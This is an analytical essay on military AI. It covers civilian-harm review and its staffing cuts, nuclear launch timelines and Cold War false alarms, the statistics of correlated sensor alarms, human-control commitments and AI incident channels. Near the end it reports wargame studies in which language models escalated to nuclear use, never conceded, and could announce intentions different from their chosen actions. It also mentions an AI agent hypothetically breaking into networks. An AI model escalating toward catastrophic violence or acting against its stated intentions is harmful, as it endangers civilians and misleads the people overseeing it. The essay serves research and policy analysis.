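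An object detector has no information about its user, so it cannot tailor its results to what that person wants to hear. Wood and colleagues make the general point that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. People can still bias a detector's results by lowering the score required to report a match. They can also bias a language model's answer by asking for evidence that a building is a command post instead of asking what the building is.

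A commander can assign a group, called a red team, to argue the other side. The team looks for other explanations of the evidence and considers how an enemy or a bystander would see the plan. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to help prevent mistaken identification of targets. Central Command brought red-team analysts into its targeting process during Operation Poseidon Archer, the strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that began in January 2024, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report does not give the number of targets the analysts challenged or removed, which would be the best evidence that red teams work.

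A red team takes skilled people away from developing targets, and it needs its own sources, or it will repeat the errors in the target file. Its members also need protection, because an officer whose job is to obstruct the commander's plan may depend on that commander for promotion.

### The inspector general's review

In 2025 the Army stopped paying its red-team instructors. The Defense Department's inspector general listed this among many cuts in a review, dated 13 May 2026, of the Pentagon's 2022 plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The review's main finding says the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025, although an appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The Pentagon had not fully completed any objective by the deadline.

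In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or greatly shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but much of the department had acted as if he had. The senior committee in charge of the programme met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 but had not met again by September 2025. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm.

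The Department of War acknowledges that the centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites Admiral Cooper as saying that Central Command's own civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one.

Many in the military had opposed cutting the civilian-protection programme. When Hegseth asked the top commanders about it, senior officers advised him to keep it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that the cuts endangered American troops and missions as well as civilians. They pointed out that a strike on the wrong target also wastes munitions.

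The programme had problems before the cuts. The committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, and people who tested the database found it still unusable. The inspector general's staff finished their evaluation in September 2025, five months before the war, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the Minab strike. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, thought the evaluation far too mild and called it a "whitewash".

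The Pentagon rejected the main recommendation, a plan for complying with the civilian-protection statutes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already complied because it had named a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. Two days after the review came out, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, accused Army Secretary Dan Driscoll of breaking the law. Driscoll suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Only Congress can abolish the centre. Just Security describes it as still active but "significantly degraded".

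The loss of the database may do the most damage to the review of AI advice, because a command cannot learn how many bad targets its reviewers miss unless somebody investigates after the strikes. In May, Cooper said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions were used. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. Unless Central Command investigates them, it cannot know what share of the bad targets its reviewers caught.

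### Can AI do the checking?

Supporters of military AI can reply that the old kind of review was never thorough. No staff could check every intelligence note, satellite image and business listing about a thousand buildings, but software might be able to. Palantir built tools for this after Minab.

The shrinking civilian-protection centre had been working on similar tools. It added a layer of civilian information to Maven's map, for use in targeting and planning, and built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse such information. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, a pilot version cut the time that the 18th Airborne Corps' civil affairs staff needed to validate civilian information by 97%. Representatives of three Army corps asked for improved versions. A defence official told The Intercept that the centre's Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

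This is good evidence that the assistant is fast, but the Department of War gives no accuracy figure. The staff may therefore have checked as thoroughly as before in 3% of the time it used to take, or they may have checked less. Speed also helps little if the information is wrong. A civilian layer would have saved the school in Minab only if the layer's data had come from a source other than the target database.

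The essay in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes using AI as a live red team that would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This might solve one of the red team's problems, because a machine has no career to protect. But the essay concedes that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. It also notes that investigators of the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which they could not do with a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. If the same model proposes a target and criticises it using the same records, it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

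False alarms are another drawback. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags all five along with 95 correct ones. At half an hour per target, people could review the flagged targets in 50 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But 19 of every 20 alarms would be false, and reviewers might start to dismiss them.

The military could test how well human review catches errors without a war. It could plant known errors in old target files, such as a clinic still listed as the military base it used to be, and count how many the staff find alone, how many the software finds alone, and how many they find together.

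### The last person to approve

When a review fails, it can be hard to say who was responsible. The analyst trusted the database, the lawyer trusted the analyst's description, and the commander trusted both. Palantir argued after Minab that the vendor supplied the software but not the data. All of them may be telling the truth about their own part, and still nobody may have had the job of checking whether the building was in military use. Annett and Giordano expect responsibility to become more diffuse as machines take over more of the work.

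In public, though, the blame often falls on one person, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if they had little control over what happened.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than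 a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The operators did make it worse, which Elish does not deny, but the plant's designers had left out readings the operators needed, and its managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

An officer who approved the Minab school from a file that described a naval facility would be in a similar position. A commander who bypassed a warning about old intelligence would not, having had both the information and the authority to wait. It would be wrong to blame only the last person to approve the strike or to excuse everyone by blaming the system. An inquiry has to establish what each person could see at the time. Annett and Giordano recommend decision logs that investigators can audit, which would help if they also recorded what was on the screen.

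Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That person would have a strong reason to check the AI's advice. But if they are rushed and see only the same file as everyone else, the rule could create a moral crumple zone, in which they take the blame for errors they had little chance to catch. The accountable person should therefore have the authority to delay the strike and demand a new image. Others, including the analyst who maintains the database entry and the commander who sets the pace, would still have to answer for what they control.

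## How much time do people have in a crisis?

A president whose officers report incoming nuclear missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide what to do, whereas a commander can usually postpone an attack on a building until someone finds a newer image. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the president's situation an inherent scarcity of time, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. It contrasts this with the induced scarcity in a targeting office whose commanders demand more targets per day.

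### From detection to decision

A long-range missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Satellites detect the hot exhaust first, and radars pick up the missiles once they rise above the horizon. If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, everything from the first detection to the American launch has to happen within the missiles' flight time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

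The Congressional Research Service does not divide up the remaining minutes, so the split in this table is only an illustration.

| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine-launched missile (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and computers report it | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Officers check the sensors and assess the warning | 2–5 | 2–4 |
| Staff reach the president and assemble a conference | 5–9 | 4–6 |
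| The president hears the options and decides | 9–18 | 6–8 |
| Officers verify and transmit the order, and crews launch | 18–23 | 8–13 |
| Margin before the first warheads land | 23–30 | 13–15 |

On these assumptions, a president facing a submarine attack has two minutes. If the staff took as long to assess the warning and assemble the conference as they do in the first column, the president would have no time.

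In an emergency conference call, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders describe the possible attack to the president and explain the options. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If time permits, the president can ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, for a different plan. To give an order, the president identifies himself with codes from a card, and Strategic Command then carries out the order.

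Nobody on the call can veto the order, and neither can Congress. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that his role in a launch would be to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. Officers can refuse an unlawful order, but the Congressional Research Service, drawing on a former head of Strategic Command, says questions about legality would more likely lead to consultations and a changed order. A missile crew has even less room to object, because it can check that an order is authentic but does not see the evidence behind it.

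Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argue that these procedures favour speed over consultation, in a passage published by NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Their objection is strongest when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because the same procedures apply even though no missile is in the air and the president could take hours or days. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use. They would not affect a response to an attack under way, when even supporters of reform agree there would be no time to consult Congress.

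### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an attack but before it lands. The United States keeps this option partly because its land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations an enemy knows. If the president waits, an attack could destroy many of the missiles and damage the system for sending orders. The threat to launch them in time is meant to convince an enemy that a surprise attack would gain nothing.

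The president is free to wait. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that US forces could "ride out" an attack and strike back with what remained, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early, so the United States would lose missiles by waiting but could still retaliate. Waiting would mean accepting nuclear explosions on American soil, one of which might kill the president. Under another proposal, "decide under attack", the president would choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set hour. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

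Critics of launch on warning argue that it could start a nuclear war over a false alarm. Its defenders reply that no president would mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Cold War false alarms give both sides some support. People recognised the errors, but the data did not always look ambiguous at first.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The strike also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected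 nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

On 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon many more. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the display gave reasons for doubt, since the number of missiles changed without any pattern and different headquarters saw different attacks. The sensors again detected no missiles. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its communications by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

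One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack by about 200 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. Gates mentions exercise data, which fits the 1979 alarm, but the hour fits the one in June 1980, so he may have merged the two.

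Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a satellite warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense to him. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The operators who checked its images could not see any missiles. Soviet radars had detected nothing, but missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon.

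Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later put the odds at about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and more senior people would have decided how to respond to his report, so saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. But a report of incoming missiles would have come at a bad time, because Soviet leaders already feared an American attack, and three weeks earlier their forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

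His main reason for doubt would not have helped in 1979, because the simulation's writers had designed the attack to look real. The officers at NORAD recognized the false alarm because they could check with the sensor stations directly instead of relying on the display.

### What is one alarm worth?

Suppose a warning sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100,000 before the alarm, it is only about 1% afterward. These numbers are invented, but they show that an attack can still be unlikely after one alarm from a very good sensor.

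Out of 10 million such occasions, 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 occasions would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so one alarm implies about a 1% chance of attack. The alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), but those odds began at 1 to 99,999.

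A second sensor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 98 in 108, or about 91%.

If a crisis has raised the initial chance to 1 in 1,000, the 10 million occasions include 10,000 attacks. The first sensor detects 9,900 of them and gives about 9,990 false alarms, so the chance of attack after one alarm is now about 50%. The sensor is no more accurate than before, and the chance is higher only because people already had more reason to expect an attack. If they have overestimated the initial danger, they will overestimate the chance of attack after an alarm by a similar factor.

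The same method shows why Petrov's doubt was reasonable. He had an idea of what an American attack would look like, which the computer's missile count did not include. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while nearly every false alarm shows only a handful. Seeing five missiles then cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to about 1%.

### Two sensors and one AI system

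The jump from 1% to 91% depends on the second alarm being independent of the first. A satellite that measures heat and a radar that measures reflected radio waves should rarely make the same mistake. But if one AI system interprets both, an error in that system can produce both alarms. For instance, it may have learned to interpret faint radar signals as missiles when there is a satellite warning. The president would then hear that two sensors agree, even though both alarms came from the same mistake.

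Even a small overlap makes a big difference. In the table below, the first column gives the share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats because the two share software. The other columns give the chance of an attack after both sensors raise the alarm.

| False alarms repeated because of shared software | Initial chance of attack 1 in 100,000 | Initial chance of attack 1 in 1,000 |
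|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 66% |

If the software repeats just 1% of the false alarms, the chance that two alarms in quiet times mean a real attack falls from 91% to 47%. If it repeats half of them, the second alarm adds almost no information. In a crisis, the president would still see a high probability in every row, which is one reason to want really independent sensors before a crisis starts.

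Older systems had the same weakness. In 1979 several headquarters saw the same false attack because they were all looking at data from one source. Petrov's computer counted five launches, but the same reflections had caused all five. The remedy is to keep people who can read the satellite and radar data without the AI and who have a separate line to the command centre. This kind of check worked in 1979, and an armed force would lose it by cutting those jobs because the combined display is better on an ordinary day.

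### Deciding in advance

A government that expects its rival's AI to act faster may decide beforehand how its own forces will respond. Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that leaders of nuclear states could feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation.

Suppose two rival countries each need ten minutes for their leaders to meet and agree on a response to an attack. One installs software that can recommend a response and send out the order in two minutes. The other now fears that it will lose its command posts before its own meeting ends, so its leaders authorise commanders, or software, to respond to certain warnings without asking them. The first country notices and does the same. Neither has gained an advantage, and leaders in both countries no longer meet before a response to those warnings. Both might prefer to restore the meetings, but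 neither can easily verify what authority the other has delegated.

Nuclear states delegated launch authority long before AI. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. In most accounts, it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

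Arrangements of this kind can reduce the pressure on leaders. If they know that their forces will retaliate even after their deaths, they can wait to see whether a warning is real. Authority to act after nuclear explosions have been confirmed can therefore give leaders more time, although it increases the danger of an unauthorised launch. The pressure that Garcia describes is mostly towards authority to act on a sensor report, which leaves leaders less time.

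Automated responses could also escalate a conflict without anyone launching a nuclear weapon. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, gives the example of an enemy who slightly distorts the data that reach a detection system, triggering a defensive reaction. Because the systems are closely linked, the error can spread before people notice. In a hypothetical exchange, one side's software blocks what it identifies as a cyberattack and puts air defences on alert. The other side's software detects the alert and moves missile launchers out of their shelters, which the first side's software then reports as preparation for an attack. Ten such steps at 30 seconds each would take five minutes, the point at which staff begin to assemble the president's conference in the illustrative timetable for a land-based missile.

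By then the leaders on both sides may put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A false alarm that would have implied a 1% chance of attack the day before would now imply a 50% chance, even if humans alone still controlled every nuclear weapon.

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, describes two other ways AI outside the nuclear forces could make leaders hurry. If AI gets better at tracking mobile missiles and submarines, a country may no longer trust its forces to survive a first strike and may prefer to use them early. If conventional and nuclear forces share communications, as the Pentagon plans, an attack on the conventional side could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear side.

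No one has reported a real crisis in which automated forces on both sides escalated like this, and Vuletić's article is a conceptual argument without data. The closest evidence comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share indexes down by about 9% during the day, mostly within minutes, before they largely recovered. A five-second pause in trading on one futures exchange helped stop the fall. The exchange could impose that pause on its traders, but nothing comparable exists for rival armed forces, which would have to agree on a pause beforehand.

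### Could AI give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue, by contrast, that it could give the president more time to decide. If software can interpret the sensor data in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes. The software may also make fewer mistakes than tired officers at night.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the president would get those minutes. Tests can show that a system is right in a very high share of cases, but not whether it is right this time, so people still have to check an alarm that could lead to nuclear war. AI systems also make mistakes that a person looking at the same image would not, as researchers have shown by making small changes to images. Officers may also be unable to tell why the software reported an attack, because its reasoning is hard to follow. Three minutes of checks would use up all the time the software saved,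 and five would leave the president with two minutes less than he would have had without it.

This objection is a good reason not to count every minute the software saves as a minute for the president, but the president could still gain some time. Officers have to check warnings from older systems too, and they could do some of the checking while staff are reaching the president. AI would save time overall if it made the checking faster, for example by recognising sunlight on clouds or test data in a live system.

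An early-warning model's accuracy would be difficult to prove, however. Dumbacher notes that good training data is hard to produce. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear missile attack, so developers must rely on test launches and simulations. A figure such as "detects 99% of attacks" would therefore describe only how well the model detects simulated attacks.

The case for AI is stronger when it saves days. Software that detects unusual fuel deliveries or troop movements a week before a crisis gives leaders time to ask questions and talk to the other side. Mistakes are less dangerous at this stage because analysts can check the finding before anyone has to act. But a week of alarming reports also makes a president more likely to believe a later missile warning, so errors in the earlier analysis can still affect a decision that has to be made quickly.

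The US military already uses some of this technology. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026, according to Kimball, that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Dumbacher writes that most upgrades to American nuclear systems replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add AI. She names planning, intelligence and early warning as the likely exceptions.

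### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint 2022 paper that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. However, "involvement" could describe an officer who checks the raw satellite data or one who forwards the software's report. The first draft of an American declaration on military AI in 2023 included a similar commitment, but the published version left that wording out.

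In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The official accounts that Kimball quotes describe a narrower commitment, which would allow AI to analyse a warning as long as a person decides how to respond. The affirmation was still an achievement, because the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland earlier that year had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

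Congress passed legislation in 2024 that makes it US policy not to let AI weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The clause that Kimball quotes applies to the steps after the president has decided, so it would not stop a president from basing that decision on a false warning.

A UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025 urged nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI-enabled command systems under human control. In their reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" and Russia said that human judgment played a decisive role. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, proposed conference wording on human control had unusually broad support until Russia called it unnecessary, and the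 drafters removed it. The conference then ended without any agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. That is possible, but they are inferring motives, and Russia had accepted the principle in its own report.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI that went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described it in two ways in one television interview. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which, taken literally, could rule out ship defences that fire at incoming missiles by themselves.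 He also said no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which would not cover anything smaller. China's official account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Nine days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

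All these commitments are easiest to keep at the last step, the decision to launch, since no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war on its own. They contain much less about the officer who interprets the warning. A country could replace everyone in Petrov's job with software and still report truthfully that a human makes the final decision. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants states to keep early-warning AI physically separate from launch systems and to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Physical separation would prevent software from launching weapons by accident, but a president who believed a false warning could still order a launch.

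### Hotlines and the AI incident channel

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and deliver. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963. It began as a teletype line rather than a telephone, because written messages reduced the risk of misunderstanding. In 1988 they also agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles.

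A notification helps only if it reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides opened President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

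The United States and China agreed on a new channel for AI incidents when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They also planned regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announcement refers to "SI incidents" because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, while the Chinese announcement refers to "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Bessent still described the channel as being set up. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command.

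It is unclear which incidents the channel will cover. Analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

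The channel would probably be of little use in the ten minutes after a missile warning. A government that had launched an attack would have reason to deny it, so a denial would be weak evidence. If an innocent government would send a denial 99% of the time and an attacker 90% of the time, receiving one would lower a 50% chance of attack only to about 48%. A denial would be stronger evidence if it came with something an attacker could not easily fake, such as access to sensor data or visible changes in the readiness of forces, but the governments would need to arrange that in advance.

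The channel could do more good earlier in a crisis. If China learned within an hour that an American AI agent had broken into a military network by accident, and received logs that its own experts could check, its leaders might not treat the intrusion as preparation for war. In that case, if a missile alarm came later, their initial estimate of the chance of an attack would be closer to 1 in 100,000 than to 1 in 1,000.

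## How could AI advice affect the decision to go to war?

Leaders usually decide whether to go to war over weeks or months, so they rarely face the time pressure of a missile warning. During that time, officials assess the threat, forecast the enemy's response, estimate casualties and rank the options. AI could contribute to any of this work, and a president or cabinet might never learn that it had.

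### What governments already use

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, write that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. They also cite reports that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, tested machine learning as a way to anticipate military aggression, and that Silicon Valley contractors worked with US special forces on a tool to predict Taliban attacks.

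An AI tool can forecast Taliban attacks much more easily than a government's decision to invade its neighbour. Insurgents attack often, so developers have many past cases to learn from and can soon compare a forecast with events. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more generally that AI needs data and many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. A model could forecast roadside ambushes well and still be of little use in predicting whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

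Military staffs routinely produce casualty estimates and ranked options, and Maven can draft courses of action. The evidence that cabinets use AI to decide on war consists mostly of companies' promises. When Palantir made Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, it said this would help officials make decisions. Scale AI, another contractor, advertises a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Neither statement shows that a minister has used the software to decide on a war, and the published accounts of Trump's decision to attack Iran mention no AI system.

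Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI "imminent and inevitable", though they admit this is speculation. They point out that people already rely on AI for serious decisions in medicine and criminal justice, that governments want to match their rivals, and that technology companies now have a commercial interest in military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while still prohibiting work on weapons, and a year later Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. These are good reasons to expect officials to use AI when they prepare advice, but weaker reasons to expect leaders to follow that advice, since leaders often ignore human experts too.

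### Erskine and Miller's four complications

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller set out four "complications" that they expected AI to bring to these decisions. Their 2026 article introduces 13 further papers on the same complications.

Software may displace the human judgement that deterrence partly depends on. Governments try to guess how the people on the other side will react, and they count on those people to feel fear and hold back. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines an autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot recognise a warning shot. If it responds as though under attack, it could start a war that neither government chose. This danger is greatest with automated defences. A leader who uses software only for advice can still recognise a warning shot, if the advice describes it accurately.

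People may also defer to the software, as some officers reportedly did to Maven, and lose skills. Erskine and Miller think language models increase this danger because their fluent answers look like the product of careful thought. In one of the 13 papers, Neil Renic argues that leaders need a moral skill, a "tragic sensibility", to ask the right questions about war, and that they will not develop it if they rely on a machine's recommendations.

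A government that relied on an AI forecast nobody could explain would find it difficult to show that a war was legitimate. Other countries and its own citizens expect it to justify going to war, and Britain later held an inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. Sarah Logan, another contributor, notes that officials normally leave documents, such as records of meetings, that investigators can use to hold them to account. Software could leave a fuller record than a telephone call does if officials kept every prompt and answer, but that record would not explain why the model made its forecast.

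The last complication is the effect on organisations. Erskine and her co-author Davis argue that as a state builds AI into its procedures, it may become worse at learning from experience and less responsive to criticism from abroad. That could weaken its respect for international limits on force. This is plausible, but the effect would take years to observe and would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a change of government.

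Erskine and Miller also expect intelligence agencies to compete. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which guard their independence, and each may develop its own AI systems. A president could then receive several conflicting AI assessments. Officials would quote whichever one helped them, which is consistent with Allison's account of bargaining inside governments. But disagreement can also be useful if two agencies use different models and data, because the president can treat conflicting forecasts as a sign that the evidence is weak.

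### Could AI calm a crisis?

Some researchers are less pessimistic. One argument in Erskine and Miller's collection is that software could narrow and rank commanders' options and help them picture how a plan would unfold. It would also not get tired during a crisis that lasts several days. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could reduce misperception and help leaders understand an adversary's fears.

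Suppose a country moves missile launchers out of their shelters because it fears an attack. Its rival's generals, who know they have no plans to attack, see the launchers as a sign of aggression. A language model could list innocent explanations for the movement, describe how the rival's own exercises look to the other country, and suggest what evidence would distinguish defence from preparation for war. A tired official might not think of all this, or might not want to say it to a president who has already decided.

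But calm advice is only good if the other side is acting defensively. A system that always found innocent explanations would have been dangerously wrong about Russia's intentions towards Ukraine in early 2022. Leaders need software that can distinguish between defensive and aggressive intentions. This ability is hard to test because there are too few past cases, which is also why wars are hard to forecast.

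### Payne's nuclear games

Researchers have studied AI advice by putting language models into simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

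In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a more elaborate simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

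On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each action by how escalatory it was but showed the models only its description, not the score.

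In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The models never chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action with a score of 450 or more, which includes a limited nuclear strike (450) but also a threat to destroy cities (850) and a final warning (950). A model that jumped from conventional fighting to a threat would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used one. If these came from three separate games in which neither side went on to use a nuclear weapon, the true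 figure would still be 17 games out of 21, or 81%.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule Payne included to represent accidents. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. The rule turned GPT-5.2's final warning in one game, and its series of tactical strikes in the other, into all-out war. The rule never replaced an action with a milder one, although real accidents can also stop an attack, such as when an order fails to arrive.

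### Deadlines and scoring

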